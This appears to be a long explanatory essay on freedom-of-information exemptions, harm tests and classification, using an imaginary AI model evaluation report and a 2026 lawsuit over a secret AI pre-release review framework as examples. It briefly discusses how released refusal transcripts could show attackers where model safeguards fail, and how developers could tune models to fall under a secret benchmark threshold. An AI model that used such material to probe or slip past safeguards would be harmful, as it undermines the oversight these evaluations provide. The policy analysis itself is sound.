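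In January 2026 the trial court again allowed the Department to withhold the whole report. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), the judge agreed that redaction could reduce the risk from criminals and the harm to the bank's competitive position. But foreign regulators had sworn that releasing even a redacted version would discourage them from cooperating with US monitors. Unlike the harm from a leaked security weakness, this harm comes from breaking an expectation of secrecy, so removing dangerous sentences doesn't prevent it. If courts readily accept this argument, a case-by-case exemption can produce the same result as a categorical one, after much more work. Leopold's case is back before the appeals court, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026) supports withholding the whole report.

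Partial release is easier when the official can separate facts from opinions. Blutstein (2026) reports in *Court opinion issued May 6, 2026* that a federal court let the Air Force redact staff discussions about how to conduct a child-abuse investigation, but not passages that recounted events.

### How a reviewer checks the decision

A requester who appeals can't see the withheld pages, so review procedures place the burden of proof on the body holding the records. In US lawsuits the agency usually also files a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 appeals court case, which lists each item withheld, the exemption claimed and the agency's reasons. The index lets the requester challenge particular refusals and saves the judge from reading every page.

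Courts expect an index to be specific, but they do not demand every detail. In September 2025 a federal court found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had repeated identical language to justify withholding classified information and had not identified what was on which page, according to the Department of Justice's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025). Another judge ruled the same month that an index need not give the role of everyone mentioned in the records, according to the Department of Justice's *Government Accountability Oversight v. SEC* (2025).

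A judge can also read the records without the requester present, which can change the result. In a case about the death of Darren Seals, an activist from Ferguson, Missouri, a judge inspected the records and ordered the FBI to release the names of local police agencies and the place where Seals's body was found, according to LAW.co, a legal website. But federal judges may refuse to inspect records. In Brown's case, Walker upheld such a refusal because the FBI's explanation was detailed and no evidence contradicted it. Requesters rarely have such evidence when they haven't seen the records. UK requesters have an advantage because they can complain to the ICO, which can require the authority to show it the withheld information.

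### Should every exemption have a harm test?

In a comparative survey of information laws for UNESCO, Toby Mendel, a Canadian lawyer who heads the Centre for Law and Democracy, endorsed a three-part rule for withholding information. The information must relate to a legitimate aim listed in the law, disclosure must threaten substantial harm to that aim, and the harm must outweigh the public interest in disclosure. Under this rule, a legitimate aim does not justify secrecy if disclosure would harm nobody, whatever type of document contains the information.

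The Tshwane Principles, which civil-society groups and academic centres completed in South Africa in 2013, apply similar reasoning to national security. They put the burden on the government to give specific reasons showing a "real and identifiable risk of significant harm". They also list the kinds of information that a government may withhold, such as the capabilities of weapons systems. The government must still show harm for information on the list, and it may not withhold other kinds of information on national-security grounds. These requirements limit officials' discretion both to add new categories and to withhold information within the existing ones.

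Mendel's organisation helped create an international rating of information laws that rewards this approach. According to the RTI Rating's *By Indicator detail*, a law starts with four points on the relevant indicator and loses one for each exemption that lacks a harm test. The scores are based on what the laws contain and are weak evidence of how they are applied. Iran and Honduras received all four points, although the comment beside each reads only "Not mentioned".

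When nearly every item in a class is dangerous, a universal harm test makes officials spend time proving the same thing repeatedly, and they may sometimes get it wrong. The test also depends on someone being able and willing to challenge an official's poor explanation.

### How case-by-case review fails

A court that rejects a boilerplate claim of harm usually gives the agency a chance to write a better one. After the 2021 ruling on the FBI's media ruse, the trial court found the government's declarations sufficient and ruled in its favour, according to the Department of Justice's *The Reps. Comm. for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2022). The D.C. Circuit's *Amara Emuwa v. DHS* describes how immigration officials filed a fuller account of the harm after the court sent the case back. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the harm was real all along and the officials had explained it badly, or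 whether they had learned what judges want to read.

Good explanations also take a lot of work. Millett contrasted the FBI's case with one in which the government explained itself well, and there it took several pages to justify redactions in two records totalling four pages. At that rate, a full defence of withholding the HSBC report would be longer than the report.

Delay is the most visible drawback. Leopold made the HSBC request in July 2019 and was still in court seven years later. In August 2026, after two earlier rounds of judgment, Judge Howell (2026) was considering a request from April 2020 in *Center for Medical Progress v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. Other people's requests can also cause delay. FOIA Advisor reports that in January 2026 a court paused one lawsuit against the FDA partly because the agency was under orders to produce more than nine million pages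 in other cases.

In national security cases, judges are reluctant to replace an agency's prediction of harm with their own. The federal appeals court in Washington generally asks only whether the claimed harm appears "logical" or "plausible". This deference is reasonable because judges lack expertise, but it means an agency may need to do little more than assert harm. The 2025 ruling against the intelligence director's office shows that the deference has limits, at least when an agency doesn't describe the harm at all.

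The mosaic argument is harder to limit. Under this argument, an agency must protect harmless pieces of information because an adversary could combine them into a dangerous whole. The Supreme Court accepted a version in *Sims*, when it let the CIA withhold innocuous details that could help identify a source. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government used the argument to withhold the names of hundreds of people it had detained. In 2003 the appeals court in Washington agreed that a full list could show terrorist groups how the investigation was progressing. Judge David Tatel dissented, objecting that the court had deferred uncritically to the government's vague explanation.

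The argument that harmless pieces of information can become dangerous when combined is sometimes correct, and it may deserve more weight now that AI models can search and combine thousands of released pages. But it undermines the second step of a harm test. If no piece is dangerous alone, the agency cannot point to a dangerous sentence, and the requester does not know what the other pieces are. Without some limit, the argument would justify withholding almost anything.

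One way to limit this argument is to require the agency to describe what the pieces would reveal together. LAW.co's summary of *Center for Immigration Studies v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) describes a case where this was possible. An agency had withheld 8,157 postal codes, 94% of those in a dataset, arguing that someone could identify migrant children in places with 49 or fewer of them. The court found that the agency had not justified that cut-off, but it also declined to order the release of all the codes. Experts can estimate a risk of identification, but a claim about what a hostile intelligence service might infer is much harder to test.

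### California's catch-all exemption

California's Public Records Act lets an agency withhold a record if, "on the facts of the particular case", the public interest in secrecy "clearly outweighs" the public interest in disclosure. This catch-all exemption names no protected interest, so an agency can start at the fourth step. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Character of exemptions* explains the formal safeguards, which are that agencies bear the burden of proof, courts must read exemptions narrowly, and the duty of partial release applies.

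*Public Interest in Nondisclosure is Greater than Public Interest in Disclosure* (Nucci, 2025), a student article in a Georgetown University law journal, argues that the catch-all exemption encourages officials to break the law. A requester can often refute an official who cites the wrong specific exemption, but a claim about the overall balance of public interest is a matter of judgement, and few requesters will spend the time and money to test it in court. The *Los Angeles Times* did so in a 1991 case and lost. The state's Supreme Court found that the specific exemption for correspondence did not apply, but it let the governor withhold nearly five years of appointment calendars under the catch-all, reasoning that they would reveal whom the governor consulted.

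Nucci gives examples of misuse but doesn't count how often it happens. In the clearest example, Nucci, then a journalism intern, asked in 2020 for prosecutors' communications about a 1918 San Diego ban on "seditious language", and the request was refused under the catch-all and on two other grounds. Some of the other examples concern delay or different exemptions. Nucci also concedes that requests in California are often more productive than federal ones, because federal agencies are so slow. The article therefore supports the narrower conclusion that an open-ended balancing test is unusually hard for a requester to challenge. It doesn't establish that California releases less than it would without the exemption.

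### The 40-page report, part by part

Suppose the department refuses to release the imaginary report under section 24, the UK's qualified exemption for national security, and the member of Parliament complains to the ICO. For pages 1 to 6, the department might argue that an attacker could use the headline results to choose a model. That risk is real but small if other available models have similar abilities. The public interest in knowing why ministers approved the model is also strongest for these pages. The department would probably have to release them, perhaps with the name of a pathogen removed.

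The 14 pages on method would probably be released in part. The biologist could learn how many attempts the testers made and how they scored the answers without seeing the questions. The department has a better case for withholding the questions, because a developer might train a later model on them.

Someone would have to read the 12 pages of transcripts with expert help. The department could withhold answers that would help someone make a weapon and release refusals and useless answers. It might object that several refusals, read together, would show an attacker where the safeguards stop working. For that objection to succeed, the department should have to explain what the combination would reveal, as the agency in the postal-code case had to.

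The 5 pages on weaknesses in the safeguards would stay secret until the developer had fixed those weaknesses, and perhaps longer if the same methods still worked on other models.

For the developer's letters on pages 38 to 40, the department would more naturally use section 43(2) and show likely commercial harm. The developer might add that it would stop cooperating with the testers if the department released anything the developer had sent in confidence. The foreign regulators made the same argument in the HSBC case. Redaction would not resolve this objection, because it applies to releasing any part of the letters. If the ICO accepted the argument for the letters, the developer could also make it about every page that depended on its cooperation, including the first six.

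The department could take longer than the usual 20 working days to weigh the public interest, and appealing the ICO's decision to a tribunal would take even longer. By then the developer might have replaced the model.

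## Court rulings on explosives maps, dams and emergency plans

Some records are useful both to an attacker and to the people an attack would hurt. Residents can use a map of the land that a burst dam would flood to learn whether they live in danger, but a terrorist can use it to estimate how much damage a breach would do. US agencies hold many such records without classifying them. For 30 years they could often withhold them under an exemption for office rules, though its text doesn't mention danger. When that practice ended in 2011, agencies turned to an exemption for law-enforcement records.

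### A harm test that judges added

In 1978 Michael Crooker asked the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms for a manual that taught new agents how to watch premises, vehicles and people. The Bureau eventually released all but portions of pages 8 to 29. It withheld those under Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". Crooker argued that citizens have an interest in how federal agents spy on them, but did not dispute that the withheld passages would help people break the law and avoid detection.

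In *Crooker v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco & Firearms* (Edwards, 1981), the full appeals court in Washington ruled for the Bureau. Under the court's test, a record was exempt if it was predominantly internal and its release would significantly risk helping people get around a law or regulation. The court relied partly on a 1966 House report that listed investigators' manuals as exempt. The Senate's report had given only routine examples, such as parking and lunch hours, but the court thought the two reports were compatible.

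The second part of the test is a harm test that Congress had not written into this exemption. A record that met it could be exempt even if it had little to do with personnel. Lawyers called the result "High 2", and courts applied it to blueprints of government buildings that stored biological agents, documents that would help hackers get into NASA's computers, and prison guidelines for controlling riots. After the September 2001 attacks, the White House encouraged agencies to use Exemption 2 for "sensitive" information, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *U.S. Supreme Court rules “High 2” exemption does not exist* (2011). The Forest Service lost when it tried to use the exemption for the nesting sites of birds.

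### Milner's request for the blast maps

The Navy stores weapons and ammunition on Indian Island in Puget Sound, Washington State. In 2003 and 2004 Glen Milner, who lived in the area, requested the base's explosives safety data to find out whether an explosion would endanger the surrounding communities. The data specified the minimum distances between stores of explosives needed to prevent one detonation from causing another, and the Navy had used the data to map how far a blast would reach.

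The Navy cited High 2 in refusing to release the maps, and two lower courts agreed. The appeals court reasoned that the maps would show a terrorist where an attack would do the most damage.

In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected that use of Exemption 2. Justice Kagan's opinion relied on the ordinary meaning of "personnel", which is human resources, as in "personnel department". That meaning covers matters such as hiring, pay and sick leave, but not charts of explosions. Kagan also pointed to Exemption 7(E), which Congress had amended in 1986 to protect law-enforcement guidelines whose release could help people break the law. She reasoned that the amendment would have achieved nothing if Exemption 2 already protected every internal record with that risk.

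The Court did not doubt that the maps were dangerous, but it pointed the government to other ways of withholding them. The Navy could classify the maps (even after receiving the request), rely on another statute through Exemption 3, or argue that the maps were law-enforcement records. If none of these worked, the government could ask Congress for a new exemption.

The opinion also cited figures suggesting that agencies had used Exemption 2 too readily. Between 1998 and 2006, their use of it rose by 344%, compared with 83% for all exemptions. These figures include routine personnel matters, so they don't show how much of the growth came from claims that disclosure would be dangerous.

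Justice Alito agreed with the ruling but wrote separately to recommend the third route. He argued that "law enforcement" includes preventing crime as well as investigating it, and that a record can qualify even if officials first wrote it for another reason. An architect's building plans, for example, may become law-enforcement records once an agency gives them to security officers.

Justice Breyer dissented because he thought the 1981 test had worked tolerably well and the alternatives left gaps. Computer passwords and safe combinations are dangerous to release, but nobody compiles them for law enforcement. Classifying building plans takes time and makes it harder to share them with local fire and police departments. He also doubted that Congress would find time to fix the problem.

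The majority's reading fits the statute's words better. Breyer's practical worry was reasonable, but Congress addressed it in under ten months, at least for the Department of Defense. Other agencies had to rely on the existing exemptions. The U.S. Department of Justice's guidance, *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner*, went through the substitutes one by one and adopted Alito's broad view of law enforcement. Agencies' citations of Exemption 2 fell from 79,544 in 2009 to 24,440 in 2011, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Government adapts to loss of “High 2” exemption*. Agencies did not necessarily release more records, since they could withhold the same pages under a different exemption.

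### Congress's answer: a class with a weighing attached

The defence authorisation act for 2012 added *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of certain critical infrastructure security information* to title 10 of the US Code as section 130e. The section defines a class of sensitive but unclassified information that would reveal critical infrastructure vulnerabilities in the defence department whose exploitation would probably lead to significant damage or disruption. The definition expressly includes explosives safety information, which Milner had requested.

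The section allows information in the class to be withheld under Exemption 3 only if the Secretary of Defense determines in writing that the public interest in disclosure "does not outweigh" the case for preventing it. The Secretary must also give reasons, which anyone can obtain on request.

Two details of the wording favour secrecy. If the interests are equal, the department may withhold the information, unlike an authority under the UK Act. And the word "likely" applies to the damage that would follow if someone exploited the vulnerability, so the department does not have to show that an attack is probable. This avoids the difficulty ordinary harm tests have with rare disasters, but it also lets a remote danger qualify.

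The first determination, in June 2012, concerned Milner's maps. Michael Rhodes, the official who made it, accepted that nearby residents had a legitimate interest in the maps, but found the likely harm "very serious and much more significant". Milner settled the case. The Navy paid more than $75,000 of the legal fees and released about 20 further pages, as well as a plan to move a burning ship away from the island and sink it before it could explode. Milner got a better idea of the hazards from these documents and some public maps, and said the new statute had produced more information than High 2.

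Rhodes's decision weighed one set of maps against the interests of an identifiable community, but the department has not always been so specific. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement of the Basis for the Determination by the Chief Management Officer* (2018) applies a single weighing to 19 kinds of record about the department's worldwide information network, including fault reports and "general test plans or test objectives". It calls the public interest in all of them "minimal" without saying what that interest might be. When an official weighs so many kinds of record at once, the case-by-case test becomes a categorical exemption again.

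Even in a narrower determination, an official can say very little about the public interest. Hershman (2020), in *Determination of the Chief Management Officer*, withheld the locations, vulnerabilities and risk assessments of the tanks and pipelines at Red Hill, a Navy fuel store in Hawaii. Hershman explained at some length how an attacker could use the information, but not why residents might want it. In November 2021, fuel from Red Hill contaminated the drinking water at the neighbouring base, and thousands of people reported symptoms. Publishing the assessments might not have prevented the leak, and some of the withheld diagrams would plainly have helped a saboteur. But the written weighing should have covered interests such as the safety of the water supply.

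### Who has to be in danger?

Exemption 7(F), Alito's preferred substitute, covers records that an agency compiled for law-enforcement purposes and whose release is reasonably likely to "endanger the life or physical safety of any individual". It has no public interest test. The exemption originally protected only law-enforcement personnel, and courts have disagreed about how far Congress widened it by changing the wording to "any individual" in 1986.

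The first important case predates *Milner*. On 19 September 2001, eight days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the environmental group Living Rivers requested maps of the areas that would flood if Hoover Dam or Glen Canyon Dam failed. The Bureau of Reclamation refused. Its security director said terrorists could use the maps to choose the dam whose failure would do the most damage and to time further attacks on bridges and evacuation routes.

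In *Living Rivers, Inc. v. US Bureau of Reclamation*, Campbell (2003) rejected the Bureau's claims under Exemptions 2 and 7(E) because the maps contained neither rules for staff nor law-enforcement techniques. The Bureau won under Exemption 7(F) because releasing the maps could endanger people living downstream. The Bureau did not have to name any of those people.

As a compromise, the group had proposed that the Bureau release only the outline of the flooded areas and withhold the water depths and the time the flood would take to arrive. This seems sensible, since the outline tells residents most of what they need. Campbell rejected the proposal based on the director's statement, without inspecting the maps. The group had submitted no evidence of its own, which made the proposal easier to reject.

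A different appeals court took a narrower view of "any individual" in 2008. The American Civil Liberties Union had requested photographs of detainees held by US forces. The government argued that publishing them could provoke violence against soldiers and civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan. The court ordered their release. It held that the phrase "may be flexible, but is not vacuous", and that it did not cover a group so large that the risk to any one member was speculative, even if someone in the group would probably be hurt.

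Congress later passed a statute protecting certain photographs from disclosure, and in 2009 the Supreme Court vacated the 2008 ruling so that the lower court could consider the new law. In 2018 an appeals court let the government keep withholding most of the pictures. The 2008 ruling is no longer binding, but its argument still matters because almost any inflammatory document could endanger someone in a large enough population.

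In 2014 the appeals court in Washington considered another case about dams, on the border with Mexico. The nonprofit group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility wanted to show that the US section of the International Boundary and Water Commission was mismanaging the Amistad and Falcon dams. There was some evidence of a real threat, as Courthouse News reported that in 2010 the Department of Homeland Security had described an alleged drug cartel plot to blow up Falcon Dam.

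In *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. United States Section*, Kavanaugh (2014) let the agency withhold parts of its emergency plans under Exemption 7(E) and the flood maps under 7(F). The agency had originally relied on Exemption 2 but had to change its argument after *Milner*. As in Campbell's earlier Utah case, it could point to the population downstream without identifying specific people.

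The ruling's larger effect was on the first requirement. The group argued that only an agency with law-enforcement functions can use Exemption 7. Kavanaugh held that the exemption depends on the record's purpose, not the agency's job, and that preventing attacks on dams is a law-enforcement purpose. PEER's *Ruling Vastly Expands Official Secrecy on Infrastructure* warned that agencies could now withhold information about dam failures and chemical spills.

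The court did not decide whether the agency could withhold the most revealing record, an expert panel's report on possible structural defects in Amistad Dam. The agency had withheld the report as internal advice under Exemption 5 rather than as a law enforcement record, and the court sent that question back for a finding on whether Mexican officials had helped write the report.

The same court settled the meaning of "any individual" in 2015, at least for its own circuit. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had requested the government's procedure for shutting down mobile networks in an emergency. In 2011, San Francisco's transit system had cut off mobile service in some of its stations to disrupt a protest, so there was reason to ask when officials thought a shutdown was justified. Boasberg (2013) writes in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*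 that one purpose of the procedure was to prevent people from detonating bombs remotely. The trial court ruled for EPIC, partly because the department could not identify who would be in danger.

The appeals court reversed, holding that an agency does not have to identify the people at risk, according to Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015). EPIC (2015) petitioned unsuccessfully for a rehearing, arguing that Congress had meant to protect people connected with investigations, such as informants, and not the public at large. According to Kenner's (2017) summary for a database of civil-rights cases, the department did not have to disclose more than a redacted version, but it had to pay $20,145.04 of EPIC's legal fees.

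The 2015 reading fits the words "any individual" better than EPIC's does. Its weakness is that 7(F) has no public interest test to limit it. When more people are in danger, it is easier to show that somebody could be hurt, but more people also have a reason to see the record.

### Reading rooms for chemical accidents

Congress dealt with the same conflict differently in 1999. The Clean Air Act requires sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to file plans with the Environmental Protection Agency. Each plan estimates how far the chemicals could spread in a worst-case accident and how many people live within that distance. The agency had intended to post the estimates online, but the FBI and others objected that a searchable national collection would help terrorists choose targets.

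The Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act of 1999 removed the worst-case data from the ordinary request system while the government weighed the risks and benefits of publication. Under rules issued in 2000, people can read paper copies in at least 50 federal reading rooms after showing photo identification and signing in. They can look up any ten sites a month, plus those around their home or workplace. They can take notes but not photocopies.

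These limits fit the danger well because a resident needs the figures for one or two local plants, while an attacker choosing a target would want to compare thousands. The scheme makes the whole collection slow to copy and leaves a record of who looked, but it doesn't keep any single figure secret, since visitors can take away whatever they write down. The drawback is that a resident has to travel, show identification and already suspect there is something worth looking up.

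Living Rivers might have accepted a similar arrangement for the dam maps. A court could not have ordered one under the Freedom of Information Act, because the Act does not allow a judge to let residents read a record while withholding it from everyone else.

### Would the 40-page report qualify?

Suppose a US civilian agency with no police powers had written the imaginary evaluation report. Before 2011, the agency could have argued that the 14 pages on method were internal instructions whose release would help developers evade a test. After *Milner*, Exemption 2 would protect none of the report.

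Under Exemption 7, the agency would first have to show that it compiled the report for law enforcement. After the 2014 ruling, its lack of police powers would not matter in federal court in Washington. It could also say that it tests models to prevent biological attacks, which are crimes. But if officials commissioned the report mainly to decide whether a model should be on the market, the report would look more like the expert study of Amistad Dam's defects than like an emergency plan. Kavanaugh notes that when agencies with mixed functions claim a law enforcement purpose, courts view the claim "with some skepticism".

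The agency could strengthen its case by sending the report to the FBI. A record counts as "compiled" if an agency gathers or uses it for law enforcement at any time before invoking the exemption, even if someone wrote it for another purpose. The agency might therefore be able to send the report after receiving a request for it and still qualify for the exemption. Whether a record is exempt would then depend partly on where officials chose to send it.

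If the report passed that test, the 5 pages on unfixed weaknesses in the safeguards would probably be exempt under 7(F), as would the 12 pages of transcripts, apart from refusals and useless answers. The agency could not name the victims of a future biological attack, or even say which country they would live in. It would not have to name them under the 2015 ruling. But it might lose under the 2008 reasoning, because the potential victims include nearly everyone, unlike the fixed population downstream of a dam, and the risk to each is tiny.

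The headline results on pages 1 to 6 are more worrying. The Bureau of Reclamation argued that flood maps would let terrorists compare dams, and the agency holding the results could argue that they would let terrorists compare models. If a judge agreed, a legislator who wanted to know why officials had approved the model could not reply that the public interest in disclosure was stronger. The approval decisions would be harder to withhold, since they would not help anyone choose a weapon.

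Exemption 7(E) protects techniques for investigations and prosecutions, and testing a company's product is not obviously an investigation or a prosecution. The agency would probably need another exemption to withhold the test questions.

Section 130e would not help this agency, because it covers only military infrastructure. A similar statute for AI evaluations would at least require an official to publish a reason for withholding the first six pages, provided that one determination could not cover every report. Congress could also put the method in a reading room, where the skeptical biologist could study it and take notes. The transcripts would be poorly suited to a reading room, because a visitor might need to remember only one step.

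## Classified information and the US framework for testing AI models

In *Milner*, the Supreme Court reminded the Navy that it could classify its blast maps to bring them under Exemption 1. The United States has two systems for making information secret. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons secret because of its subject, while a presidential order lets officials classify information about other security matters only if they decide that releasing it would do damage. The Atomic Energy Act already limits what the public can learn about nuclear-related tests of AI models. The government is relying on Exemption 1, among other exemptions, in a lawsuit over its framework for reviewing models before release.

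### Information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear materials they need, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Data that fits this definition is restricted even if nobody has marked it as classified or predicted that it would cause harm. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data, so it can cover a physicist's calculations at home as well as a report from a weapons laboratory. Lawyers call such information "born secret". It stops being Restricted Data only when the Department of Energy determines that publication would not create an undue risk to the country's defence and security.

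In 1979 the government used the Act to stop *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, from printing an article on the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb. Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance journalist with no security clearance who had worked out the principle from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants.

In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing the article while the case continued. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a bomb faster, though he did not think it would let anyone build one at home. Warren reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war.

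Because the Constitution protects the press, Warren considered the harm from publication as well as whether the article contained Restricted Data. Using a test from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, he found that the harm would be grave, direct, immediate and irreparable. Even the strictest categorical rule in US law therefore needed a harm test when the government applied it to a publisher instead of its own files.

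The ban lasted a little over six months. The government had declassified a report with similar information by mistake, and a researcher found it on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, describing much of the same design. The government moved to drop the case the next day, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. No appeals court ruled on whether the Act allows the government to silence people who used only public sources.

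The government had also made its problem worse by suing, because the lawsuit revealed that Morland had got something important right. A rule that covers guesses by private individuals is hard to enforce without confirming which guesses are correct.

### Nuclear tests of AI models

A language model that combined published physics into a working weapon design would be doing roughly what Morland did. Its answer could be Restricted Data under the Act's definition even if every fact it learned from was public, although no court seems to have considered the point. This makes it difficult for a developer to test its own model, because staff without clearances can't see the secret information they would need to tell whether a dangerous answer is correct.

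The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, a safety report published with the models in May 2025, states that Anthropic, their developer, does not run nuclear or radiological evaluations itself. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after US nuclear weapons, tests the models instead. It gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic does not publish the results.

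In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the agency to build a classifier, an AI system that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs in a form that the company's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic then tested the classifier on artificial conversations, and it was 96% accurate in preliminary results.

This arrangement is a form of tiered access, and it produced a useful safeguard without giving uncleared staff the secrets it was based on. It does much less for accountability, because a legislator can learn that the agency tested a model and how often the classifier was right, but not how much the model could have helped a weapons programme without the classifier.

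Suppose the imaginary 40-page report had been about nuclear weapons and a US agency had written it. Any transcript that contained real design information would be Restricted Data, as would any part of the method that gave the correct answers. A transcript in which the model refused to help would contain no such data, and the officials' reasons for approving the model probably wouldn't either. The Restricted Data category applies to a very broad range of people, but because it is defined by subject, it would cover less of this report than an exemption for all evaluation reports would. However, only people with clearances can check which parts it covers.

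### Classification by an official's decision

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, governs most other classified information. To classify information under the order, an official with that authority must find that the government owns, produced or controls it and that it falls within one of eight subjects, such as intelligence activities or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. The official must also determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify the information, the official must leave it unclassified.

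The order sets three levels of classification according to the harm that disclosure could be expected to do to national security: damage for "Confidential", serious damage for "Secret" and exceptionally grave damage for "Top Secret". Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. Outsiders have difficulty enforcing these prohibitions because the people who can read a classified document usually work for the government that classified it.

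| | Atomic Energy Act | Executive Order 13526 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes information secret | Its subject | An official's decision |
| Whose information it covers | Anyone's | Information the government owns, produced or controls |
| When officials consider harm | When they decide whether to remove information from the class | Before they classify information |
| When secrecy ends | When the Department of Energy removes the information from the class | On a set date or event, normally within 25 years |
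| Who can change the rules | Congress | The president |

Officials make relatively few fresh decisions under the order, although it looks like a case-by-case exemption. An official writes a classification guide that lists the secret facts about a programme and the classification level of each. Other employees then mark new documents by following the guide or copying the markings on earlier documents, without having to judge the damage again. The Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors the system, counted about 39,000 original classification decisions in the 2016 fiscal year and about 55 million of these derivative ones.

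Guides save time and make decisions more consistent. They also apply a judgement about one piece of information to everything that resembles it. Suppose a guide classified as secret any test result showing that a model could find serious software flaws. That might be sensible when only one model has the ability, but the entry would still apply once free models could do the same. The order requires agencies to review their guides at least every five years, which is a long time in AI. Someone who thinks a document no longer needs protection can request its declassification, and an appeals panel of senior officials has at least partly overruled agencies in most of its decisions.

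The order also requires officials to mark which portions of a document are classified. In the imaginary report on biological weapons, an official could mark the dangerous transcripts and the unfixed weaknesses as secret and leave the first six pages unclassified. Portion marking should make partial release easier if officials do it carefully.

### A secret framework for reviewing models

The government drew a similar line in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 to set up a system for reviewing AI models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says that Section 3(a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to decide when a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework, which the order does not designate as classified. Under this framework, developers would give the government up to 30 days of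 exclusive access to a covered frontier model before release, and selected "trusted partners" could also use it early.

Keeping the benchmark secret is easy to defend, since a developer that knew the threshold could try to make its model score just below it. The case for hiding the rest of the framework is less clear. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) quotes a critic who accepted there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding "how the program works".

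On 3 August an unnamed White House official told Axios, a news outlet, that the framework was complete. The official declined to describe it, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune (2026) reported that the next day the White House showed it to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune called the document a "current draft", which matters for one of the exemptions the government later claimed.

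Some of the contents reached the press. According to news reports cited in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the framework covers closed models whose advanced capabilities could pose a risk to national security, but does not define either term clearly. It leaves out models that anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the developer would hold the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it and restrict its own employees' use of it.

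The framework is voluntary, but a company deciding whether to join might reasonably have considered that the government had already acted against a developer without it. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which led the company to suspend two models worldwide. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June.

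### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent records requests to four agencies on 7 August. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), the group asked for the framework's complete text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the framework. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse that works with AI companies to find and fix software flaws. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security, and asked the federal court in Washington to order a response by the end of the month.

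Protect Democracy bases its argument for disclosure on accountability. It argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that courts cannot review an action they cannot identify. Companies outside the programme do not know why the government excluded them. In its complaint, Protect Democracy says it is seeking only the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", not the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

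Six declarations support the request for speed, five of them from people outside the organisation. Josh Becker, a California state senator, told the court that he was considering a bill on AI standards and could not tell whether it would conflict with the federal rules. Arthur Rothrock, whose legal-software company lost access to Anthropic's two models in June, did not know whether competitors were among the roughly 100 organisations that reportedly receive models early. Griff Bohm, an investor in companies that test AI systems, supported government review before release but argued that nobody could build products to meet a standard they could not read.

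These declarations are good evidence that secrecy has drawbacks, although everyone who signed one had an interest in disclosure. Other groups shared the concern. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signers urged the president to release the framework. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had signed it.

The government's first response, in mid-September, was 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) found almost nothing in them except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September the parties filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record. According to The Information's *Trump Administration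 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government later refused to release the information despite a September agreement.

That refusal came on 30 October in a letter on behalf of all four agencies. They had found 30 records with a total of 60 pages, and they withheld every page. With the letter came a Vaughn index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises its contents:

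| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before release | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Protect Democracy also requested records of the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, but the index lists none. The agencies may have no written terms, or their search may have missed them.

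### The government's four grounds

Protect Democracy filed its main arguments before the government claimed any exemption, so those arguments address some of these grounds only indirectly. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

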